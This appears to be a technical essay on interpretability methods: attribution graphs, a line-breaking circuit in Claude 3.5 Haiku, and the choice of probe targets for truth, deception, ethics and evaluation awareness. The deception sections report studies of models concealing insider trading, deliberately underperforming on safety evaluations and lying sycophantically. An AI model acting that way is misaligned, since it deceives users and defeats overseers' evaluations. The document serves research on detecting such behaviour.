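*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to trace contributions between sparse features through a whole language model. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a model trained to approximate the MLP's output as a sum of sparse features:

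MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant.

Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes to the residual stream, and fᵢ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. To get fᵢ, the transcoder takes a weighted sum of the MLP's input and sets it to zero if it is below a threshold. Each feature therefore contains a linear probe trained without labels. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers, so the graph doesn't need a new copy of it at each layer.

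*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to turn these features into an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. Run the model and record which features are active. For each MLP, add an error node, which contains the part of the true output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.
2. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values for this prompt. The paths from one feature to the next are then linear.
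3. Choose a target number, usually an output token's score, and compute its gradient at each earlier point in the residual stream.
4. Multiply each feature's activation by its direction, and take the dot product with the gradient. The result is the feature's direct effect on the target, and the graph shows it as a weighted edge.
5. Repeat the calculation with the influential features as targets, then remove weak nodes and edges.

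The starting point can also be an internal feature. *DifFRACT* (2026), for instance, traces a feature for cat eyes in an image generator.

A graph can suggest a fused target when two families of features feed into the same later feature. If one family raises it and the other lowers it, a difference is an obvious candidate. But step 2 hides some products. If the researcher holds b at 3, the product ab becomes 3a, so when a is 2, a gets a credit of 6 and b gets none. The total is now correct, but b has disappeared from the graph. Attention patterns come from products of this kind, and one of them was central to the best-documented case of a researcher using a graph to correct probe targets.

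### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model's input tokens don't come with character counts, so it has to compute the length of each line. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit, since it would bring the line to only 46.

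The researchers studying line breaking first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They hadn't realised they needed to distinguish the number of characters so far from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to store the width only at newline tokens. In hindsight, some of their probes had targets that fused the current position with the line width, which the model kept separate. This was the reverse of the Othello case, where researchers probed for colour when the network had combined colour and turn into ownership.

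In the attribution graph for the aluminum example, separate features represented the current position and the previous line's width. Both led to features for the distance from the limit. Together with a feature for the planned word "aluminum", these distance features activated a late feature for words that would exceed the limit. This late feature was the most influential in the graph.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the model represents it |
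|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | 42 | Tokens in the line, from the earliest layers |
| Line width | 50 | Newline tokens |
| Characters remaining | 8 | Current token, from about a third of the way through the model |
| Length of the next word | 9, with the space | Current token, in late layers |

The researchers had to identify these quantities themselves. Dozens of features in the graph responded to newlines or wrapped text, and reading examples of when they were active didn't make the differences clear. So the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose, rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and plotted each feature's average activation against the number of characters so far on the line. Ten features had smooth profiles, each covering its own range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts.

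Varying the width was essential because if every line had a limit of 50, the characters so far and the characters remaining would always add up to 50, and a linear probe for one would be equally accurate for the other. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* has this limitation because it trained a small transformer on text with a single fixed width. A curve that orders the character counts appeared in the model's activations just as its line breaks became accurate, but the curve could equally represent characters remaining.

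### What the probes and interventions added

Once the researchers knew what to look for, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1, and it predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, that would mean a typical error of about five characters, which is enough to get many line breaks wrong.

As with the circular number features in arithmetic, a high linear score doesn't mean the model stores the count along a single line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count, and the resulting 150 points lie on a twisting curve that resembles a helix. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features mark positions along the curve, and the two or three active at a time together locate the count.

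They also trained a 150-way classifier, with one class per count. Its typical error was about five characters, so it was no more precise than the regression probe would be under the assumption above. It was useful because the researchers could pass its 150 sets of weights through individual attention heads to see how each head transformed the counts.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains it from one early layer did much more harm when the next token was a newline than when it wasn't. The researchers also changed the count at the end of the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another, at three neighbouring layers and the last two tokens. This changed whether the model predicted a newline, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough.

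The curve may not be a better training target than the count itself. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared several ways to fine-tune a model on line breaks. The error was 7.3 characters after training that pushed the activations towards an idealised helix, 7.9 after training through a regression probe for the count, and 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

### Combining the two counts

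The model uses attention to compare the number of characters so far in the line, i, with the line width, k. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query. In a type of head called a boundary head, the query encodes i and the newline's key encodes k.

A simplified version shows how this works. Place both counts on a circle, with each character a turn of 1.8°. Let the head rotate the query forward by eight characters, or 14.4°. The dot product is then

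cos(1.8° × (k − i − 8)),

which is largest when eight characters remain. If each count were a single number, the dot product would just be i × k.

| Characters so far | Line width | Characters remaining | One-dimensional code: i × k | Circular code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 9,200 | 1 |
| 42 | 100 | 58 | 4,200 | 0 |

No threshold on i × k can separate the first two rows from the third, but the circular code separates them easily. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason for the curve. The other reason is precision, because 150 well-separated points on a line would need a very wide range of values.

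This head shows both gradient patterns. It multiplies the query's coordinates by the key's, so the gradient for each coordinate depends on the other vector, as in a product. But the result depends only on k − i, so the gradients for k and i themselves are equal and opposite, as in a difference. The right probe target for the head's output is therefore k − i, the number of characters remaining, even though the head computes it by multiplication.

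In the real model's residual stream, the probe weights for the two counts have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and equal counts match best. After the boundary head's transformation, the similarity is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger line width. A random head in the same layer produces almost no such pattern.

An ordinary attribution graph can't show this comparison because it holds attention patterns fixed. The researchers' first graph had edges from the previous newline to the features that predict a new one, but it didn't show why the head attended to that newline. They separately traced the attention score to pairs of features, one on the newline and one on the current token. The strongest newline feature represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the strongest current-token feature represented a count of 35 to 50. The previous line's length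 and the current character count were the two quantities they needed to probe separately.

One boundary head can't identify the number of characters remaining, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. To study this sum, the researchers trained probes for the number of characters remaining, up to 40. Two dimensions captured 92% of the variance. Removing them mainly harmed newline predictions, and replacing the encoded number with another changed whether the model broke the line.

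To decide whether the next word fits, the model needs only the sign of the difference between the characters remaining and the word's length. In late layers, it represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary calculated from average activations had an AUROC of 0.91 on real text. Some of the error occurs because the model can't always predict the next word.

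Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", a string that marks positions in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. Those with a larger effect were mostly related to code or used as separators, and many of them also drew attention away from the newline.

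Some of the circuit is still unknown, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles multi-token words. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that the mechanism may be unusually clear because the model is so good at this task. They could parameterise the curve because the count is a known number, which would be much harder for a concept such as honesty.

### Features with large weights and features with large effects

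A researcher might try to identify what a probe measures by listing the sparse features with the largest weights in it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether these are also the features that influence the model's answer. They used a probe for true statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A sparse autoencoder split the layer 20 activation into 16,384 features.

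They ranked the features in two ways:

- by probe weight, |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ the feature's;
- by output sensitivity, the average size of the gradient of the score for "True" minus the score for "False".

The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This is far more than the 0.02 and 2.4 expected by chance, but the lists are mostly different. The next experiment removed sets of 16 features and measured how often the answer changed and how far the probe's readout moved.

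| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists changed 27% of answers. Removing more than about 96 reduced the effect, because lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so garbled output didn't cause the changes.

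Both rankings leave out how active a feature is. Removing feature i subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation, which changes the probe's readout by fᵢ(w · dᵢ) and the output by roughly fᵢ times the gradient. Removing a feature therefore has no effect on inputs where fᵢ is zero, however large its weight or gradient. This probably explains much of why neither ranking did well alone. The set in the top row came from a procedure that learned which features, weighted by their activations, best reproduce the probe's readout. That set moved both the readout and the answers the most, so the two effects aren't generally opposed. A fairer test of output sensitivity would rank features by activation times gradient, as in the attribution formula.

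Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, slightly more than any set in the table, so the results don't show that the direction is irrelevant to the output. The advantage of the shared features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The evidence covers only one model, one layer and one probe, but it is a good reason not to infer a probe's target from its largest weights, which may belong to features that are rarely active.

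### Tracing a graph back from a probe's score

A probe's score is a number computed from activations, so it can be the starting point of an attribution graph. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, call this Concept-Targeted Attribution. The target is

S = θ · x,

where x is the residual stream at the last token and θ is the probe's direction. They took θ from the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples, scaled to length 1.

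One study trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each concept, it used the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply. It argues that a layer with higher accuracy may just be carrying information that earlier layers computed.

For each prompt, they built one graph from the probe's score and another from the score of the predicted next token. They then removed either the features that appeared in only one of the graphs or those that appeared in both, and reran the model. The table gives the average probe score for Gemma-2-2B, followed by the share of prompts on which the predicted token changed.

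| Features removed | Toxicity | Sentiment | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 28.3 | −21.4 | 41.9 |
| In the probe graph only | 41.3, 0% | −12.1, 0% | −16.4, 0% | 29.8, 25% |
| In the output graph only | 101.8, 100% | 28.7, 100% | −20.9, 92% | 41.8, 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5, 38% | 0.6, 30% | −11.2, 17% | 2.9, 67% |

For toxicity, removing about 190 features found only in the probe graph cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing about 350 features found only in the output graph changed the token every time and hardly affected the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits produce the internal concept and the output.

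The evidence for separate circuits is weaker than this suggests. Removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe changed the predicted token on 25% of prompts, so these features also affect the model's output. Removing the features that appear in both graphs lowered the truthfulness score by 38.9, compared with 12.0 for the probe-only features. Even for toxicity, the shared features had a slightly larger effect on the score than the probe-only ones.

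The selection method also makes some separation likely, because it picks probe-only features for having a large estimated effect on the probe and a small one on the output, and output-only features for the reverse. The ablations confirm that these estimates hold reasonably well in the real model, but they don't show that the model has two distinct mechanisms. Any output-only feature after the probe's layer couldn't have changed the probe's score. The output-only sets were also larger, with about four times as many features as the probe-only set for reasoning. Ablating random sets of the same sizes would show how many token changes come just from removing hundreds of active features.

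### Why a graph does not validate the probe's target

A graph shows how a score arises, whatever the score measures, and any direction θ has one, even a random direction. Palit and colleagues traced the truthfulness probe's score in Llama-3.2-1B to a small set of features, even though the probe was right only 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing.

In the first worked example, a network stores only d = a − b, and a researcher trains a probe for a. When b varies little, the probe's score is 0.96(a − b). If an earlier layer represents a and b separately, a graph for this score leads back to a with a gradient of 0.96 and to b with a gradient of −0.96. Ablating the features for a would change the score, as the researcher expects. The graph and the ablation are both correct, but neither shows that the score measures a.

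The same graph could reveal the mistake if the researcher looked at all of its inputs, especially the unexpected ones. A probe that measured only a shouldn't depend on b. Equal and opposite gradients for a and b suggest that it measures their difference instead.

The graphs in Palit and colleagues' study contain several such warnings:

- The toxicity data consist of toxic sentences and harmless rewrites, which they say forces the probe to detect harmful intent. But two features from the first layer explain much of the variation in the probe's score, and they respond to insults about mental capacity and to swear words and slurs. The probe may largely be detecting offensive vocabulary.
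- The feature with the most weight in predicting the sentiment probe's score is active on 87 of 100 film reviews, to almost the same degree on positive and negative ones. It seems to detect the type of text.
- One feature occurred in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no factual-recall prompts. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the reasoning probe may partly detect a type of question.
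- An important feature for truthfulness responds to place names, which are common in the training statements.

These observations identify nuisance attributes for the researcher to vary. For toxicity, one could test threats that contain no offensive words and neutral reports that quote such words. The observations don't prove that the targets are wrong, because a probe can combine many such clues into something close to the intended concept.

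Palit and colleagues also found that the shape of a graph predicts a probe's accuracy, although even a perfect prediction wouldn't help to choose a target. A predictor trained on 35 measurements of the graph, such as the number of edges and how concentrated the influence is, reached an R² of 0.84 for Gemma. However, it was tested on layers whose neighbours were often in its training data, and from the middle layers onwards, neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features. For Llama, the predictor was not clearly better than chance at telling good layers from bad ones within a concept.

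Another of their claims concerns whether the four concepts lie along separate directions. They report that the directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.069, and take this as a property of the model. But they had first applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its overlap with the earlier ones. For two directions θ₁ and θ₂ of length 1, it replaces θ₂ with

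θ₂ − (θ₁ · θ₂)θ₁.

The dot product of the corrected direction with θ₁ is zero whatever the original angle was. Directions with an initial cosine similarity of 0.9 would also pass the test, so the result can't show that the model separates the concepts. The low similarities also don't apply to the directions used in the graphs, which were the original ones. Testing whether the concepts overlap would require comparing the directions before the correction, using data in which the concepts vary independently.

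### Local estimates, missing parts and human labels

A gradient describes the network only near one input. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a − b), with a = 1 and b = 2. The output and both gradients are zero, so attribution patching assigns no importance to either factor, even though raising a to 4 would raise the output to 2. Nanda considers missed components of this kind a more serious problem than false alarms, because a researcher who checks only the top candidates with real patches will find the false alarms but never test the components that were missed.

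Attribution graphs have the same limitation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that freezing the nonlinear parts makes the model linear only around the given input. A researcher who wants a target that works in general has to compare graphs for many prompts. In Palit and colleagues' study, the graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as random features.

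Transcoders also leave part of the computation unexplained. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that its transcoders miss 15% to 20% of the variance in MLP outputs. Error nodes keep the totals correct but don't show what the missing part computes. If a network stores a fused quantity in that missing part, no feature in the graph will point to it as a probe target. The same paper warns of circular reasoning when ablation tests assume that the circuit is complete.

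People or other language models have to label each feature, and a label based on a few examples can leave out a second variable. For example, three of Haiku's features respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at every line width, another is more active on long lines and the third is more active near the limit. A researcher who labelled all three "20 to 45 characters" would miss that two of them also depend on the line width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models with public weights, found that automatically generated descriptions of such position features can also be wrong.

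Labels are more trustworthy if they predict the result of an intervention. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, group features by their responses to a small set of prompts about a chosen concept. They tested the resulting labels on Gemma-2-2B with 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and the groups had the predicted effect in all four factual domains they studied. The prompts still depend on the researcher's idea of which concepts matter. Prompts about line width and word length might not reveal a feature for characters remaining unless someone varied the two counts together.

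## Choosing targets for truth, deception and moral judgement

In Othello and arithmetic, a short program can compute every candidate target. For truth, deception and moral judgement, people have to supply the labels, and one label often combines several variables. For example, the statements labelled "true" in a dataset may also all be affirmative, or all be what the user wants to hear.

### Truth and negation

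Researchers usually train truth probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." A probe trained only on affirmative statements works on new topics but fails on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

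Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G encodes truth, and t_P encodes truth multiplied by polarity.

In affirmative statements p = 1, so τ and τp are equal, and a probe trained only on these statements learns the sum t_G + t_P. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, its readout is proportional to τ + τp:

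| Statement | τ | p | τp | τ + τp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two terms add for affirmative statements and cancel for negated ones. Polarity plays the same role as the constant feature b in the earlier XOR example, so the probe gives the wrong answer on negated statements if t_P is the longer direction.

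The product τp is the truth of the statement with "not" removed, which in this case is whether the city is in the country. "The statement is true" and "the city is in this country" are therefore different targets, but their labels are identical on affirmative statements.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. The truth direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on the two kinds of statement together. The other direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found no third large direction when they added German statements and sentences with "and" or "or".

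Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves most of the problem. With this balance, ordinary logistic regression was right 94.6% of the time on unseen topics, and a classifier built from the truth direction and a separate polarity direction was right 93.9% of the time. But balancing polarity doesn't remove every correlated attribute. After Bürger and colleagues deleted both truth directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics.

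### From matching to truth

Which of these two targets is better depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they became accurate only in the middle layers.

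The lengths of the two directions explain this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%, so one would expect the probe's answers to be reversed. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 as a stage in the computation rather than a general property of truth representations.

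They also conclude that early probes mainly capture polarity. But a probe for polarity alone would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on negated statements, which all have the same polarity. An AUROC near 0 fits a probe for τp much better. The model may first look up whether the city and country match and apply the negation later, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

Truth is harder to probe when the model has to calculate something first. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", each with two cities listed, had an AUROC of 0.57 when tested on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The labels record whether each statement is correct, but Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer the same questions. If the model miscounts, even a perfect probe for what it represents as true would score badly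 against these labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to avoid labels. The researcher completes each question with both possible answers, such as "It is positive" and "It is negative" for a film review, and looks for a direction along which the two completions get opposite values.

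Let s be the review's sentiment and l the appended answer, each 1 for positive and −1 for negative. The completed text is correct if s and l match, so the intended target is the product s·l, an XOR of sentiment and answer. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the two copies are correct, training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both. A probe that only detected l would also satisfy both terms. To prevent this, CCS first normalises the activations separately for each ending, which removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative".

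In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this objective doesn't pick out only probes for knowledge, because for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe has zero loss and classifies questions by that feature. They demonstrated the problem by adding "Banana" to both copies of half the reviews and "Shed" to both copies of the rest. Let b be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The table gives p⁺ and p⁻ for three possible probes on a positive review.

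| Probe detects | Review with "Banana" | Review with "Shed" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| s·l | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| b·l | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.5 |

The word alone is a bad solution for CCS, but b·l, the product of the word and the appended answer, is as good as the intended target. CCS classifies a review by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With the b·l probe, this average is 1 for every "Banana" review and 0 for every "Shed" review.

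A linear probe can find b·l only if the network stores this product. Suppose the network stores both s·l and b·l, as s·l·m + b·l·n, where m and n are vectors. Subtracting one copy's activation from the other's cancels everything that doesn't depend on l and leaves 2(s·m + b·n) after normalisation. Principal component analysis on these differences will therefore find sentiment if m is longer and the random word if n is longer.

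In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, all the unsupervised methods did well on sentiment without the random words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to 50%. Principal components and clustering instead identified the random word accurately, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

In a more realistic test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers. Each prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", and a speaker who copies Alice would agree with her, so the probes may have detected which ending fits the story. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same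 difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS relies on the hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after normalisation. Normalising the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts separately would remove b·l and leave s·l, but normalising positive and negative reviews separately would remove s·l. The researcher therefore still has to decide which feature is the distraction.

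### Four variables behind a deception label

A deception probe needs more than a truth label, because an answer can be false without being deceptive. At least four variables matter: whether the answer is false, whether the model takes it to be false, whether the answer is meant to mislead, and whether the model is playing an assigned role.

| Answer | False | Taken to be false | Meant to mislead | Assigned role |
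|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Paris is in Italy", from a model told to play a dishonest person | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An estate agent in a story denies a termite problem | Yes | Yes | Within the story | Yes |
| The agent mentions only the rooms without termites | No | No | Within the story | Yes |
| A correct answer changed to match the user's opinion | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |

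A researcher can check the first variable against the facts and the last against the prompt. The middle two are hard to label because they depend on the model's internal state, which the probe is supposed to reveal. Asking the model doesn't give reliable labels, since a model that has just lied may lie again.

In practice, people label the clear cases and leave out the rest. Bürger and colleagues tested their truth probes on role-play scenarios, including the estate agent. Each scenario had one version with an incentive to lie and one without. The first author sorted 208 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The remaining 104 were ambiguous or fitted neither category. The next table shows how accurately probes trained only on simple factual statements classified the clear cases.

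| Probe | Unseen factual topics | Clear role-play cases |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and polarity directions | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

The first and third probes are equally good on facts but differ by about 15 points on lies, so accuracy on facts isn't enough to choose between them. The test also can't show that any of the probes detects an intention to mislead, because in the clear cases the lies were false and the honest replies true, so a probe for falsehood in the context of the story would get a perfect score.

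The choice of non-deceptive examples for comparison also matters. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained several kinds of deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 2025. They tested them on scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression did best at separating deceptive responses from conversations unrelated to deception, but a probe could do this partly by detecting the subject of the conversation. Comparing deceptive with honest responses to similar situations is a stricter test, which the researchers also ran.

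### How training pairs change what a probe detects

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes trained on different kinds of pairs from the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Five datasets covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Two more covered unusual kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science question without any context. It then gets the question again from a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. A switch to the user's answer counts as a lie, and the control is a case where the model keeps its original answer.
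- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement now counts as a lie because it violates the instruction.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. Probes from earlier studies also failed on the two kinds of lying.

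Part of the failure on expectation-inverted lying comes from how the label is defined. Let r be 1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for the dishonest-person prompt. The honesty label is then τ·r, another XOR. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly should have an AUROC of 0, since the labels are reversed, and a probe for compliance with the prompt should have an AUROC of 1. The truth probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they measured neither cleanly. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it had partly learned to treat false statements as honest.

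The sycophancy label may cover answers that aren't lies. If a user with a doctorate in mathematics prefers answer A, that is some evidence for A, and the model may change its answer because it now represents A as correct. In that case, a truth probe should not flag a lie. The two halves of each pair also differ in which answer the user prefers, so a sycophancy probe could detect that difference instead. The probe's high score on its own data therefore doesn't show that the model represents its answer as a lie.

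A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside narrow ones. They found several general directions with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated erasure method, and the first five were accurate across the datasets. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked on one dataset and were near chance on the others.

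A joint probe may just add up several narrow detectors, a possibility that Ying and colleagues raise. They shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the directions they had found and measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most narrow directions increased this log ratio, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio itself changed by only 5% to 7%, and a factual test favours directions trained on facts, so this is weak evidence about which variable the model uses.

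The failure on sycophancy also depends on the model's training. Probes for the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, which were trained further to act as assistants, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. A target that transfers moderately well before this training can therefore need new data afterwards.

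### Probes for ethical frameworks

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models represent different ethical theories or only a single distinction between acceptable and unacceptable. They used ETHICS, a benchmark with separate datasets for deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on the final token in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

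In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the accuracy of probes on the datasets they were trained on peaked at 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Accuracy on other datasets varied widely, with the deontology probe scoring 67% on virtue and the commonsense probe 51% on justice. Xu and colleagues conclude that this uneven transfer rules out a single good–bad dimension.

The labels make this conclusion doubtful, because the five tasks require different kinds of answer. In the virtue task, the answer is yes if a behaviour reflects a given trait, so cowardly behaviour paired with the trait "cowardice" gets a yes even though the behaviour isn't good. In the utilitarian task, each prompt presents two scenarios in random order and the answer is the preferable one, so the label depends on the difference between two values, a − b. A model could do both tasks using one variable for moral acceptability, but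 a probe for that variable would transfer to neither.

Commonsense and justice are easier to compare, since the target in both is approval, but accuracy may be the wrong score. Suppose the commonsense probe ranks the justice scenarios perfectly, but their different wording shifts all its readouts above the threshold for "acceptable". Its accuracy would be about half if the classes are balanced, while its AUROC would still be 1, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

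A shift of this kind would also produce the overconfidence that Xu and colleagues found. Their probes' expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, exceeded 0.4 on transfers to other frameworks. For example, a probe that is 95% confident and right 51% of the time has an error of 0.44. Xu and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to features shared between frameworks, but these scores don't distinguish that explanation from a shift.

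Ying and colleagues' results add to the doubt. In the same 70B model, they trained probes on data from the commonsense part of ETHICS, and the probes transferred well to factual truth when scored by AUROC. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Ying and colleagues used a different layer and averaged over tokens. Still, a probe that transfers from everyday morality to facts about triangles may measure something broader than either, such as whether a statement is normal or expected.

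Later checks by Xu and colleagues further weaken the ethical interpretation. When they rephrased the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original scenarios. Shifting activations along the probe directions changed whether the models preferred option A or B but didn't make their ethical answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues warn that the probes may partly detect "distributional signatures" left by how each dataset was constructed.

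One result connects the probes to behaviour. When the deontology and utilitarian probes gave conflicting outputs with high confidence, the models' answers varied more between repeated runs, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. Difficult scenarios could cause both the conflict and the variation, and Xu and colleagues haven't controlled for difficulty.

### How far a direction depends on its wording

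Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured the effect of wording alone. The concept was evaluation awareness, or whether the model represents a prompt as a test rather than ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. For each pair, Noël took the direction to be the difference between the average activations under the two framings.

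When two directions were calculated from the same pair of wordings on separate halves of the tasks, their cosine similarity was 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of 0.37. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all wordings. Another 40% was specific to the wording for tests, and 32% to the wording for ordinary use.

Two probes with low cosine similarity can still measure the same thing, because they may differ only along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the comparison by the covariance of the test data. The weighted similarity predicted how well probes transferred between datasets with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This isn't very surprising, since the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test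 data, but it is still a better check than ordinary cosine similarity of whether two probes agree.

Noël's scores also varied with wording. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher who tried only one pair could conclude either that larger models are more aware of being tested or that they are less aware of it.

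The test data were also easy to classify without any concept of evaluation. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt had an AUROC of 0.993. Directions that Noël built after randomly flipping the labels reached 70% to 116% of previously published scores for the same models. These scores are high partly because the method reports the best of many layers, which favours directions that score well by chance.

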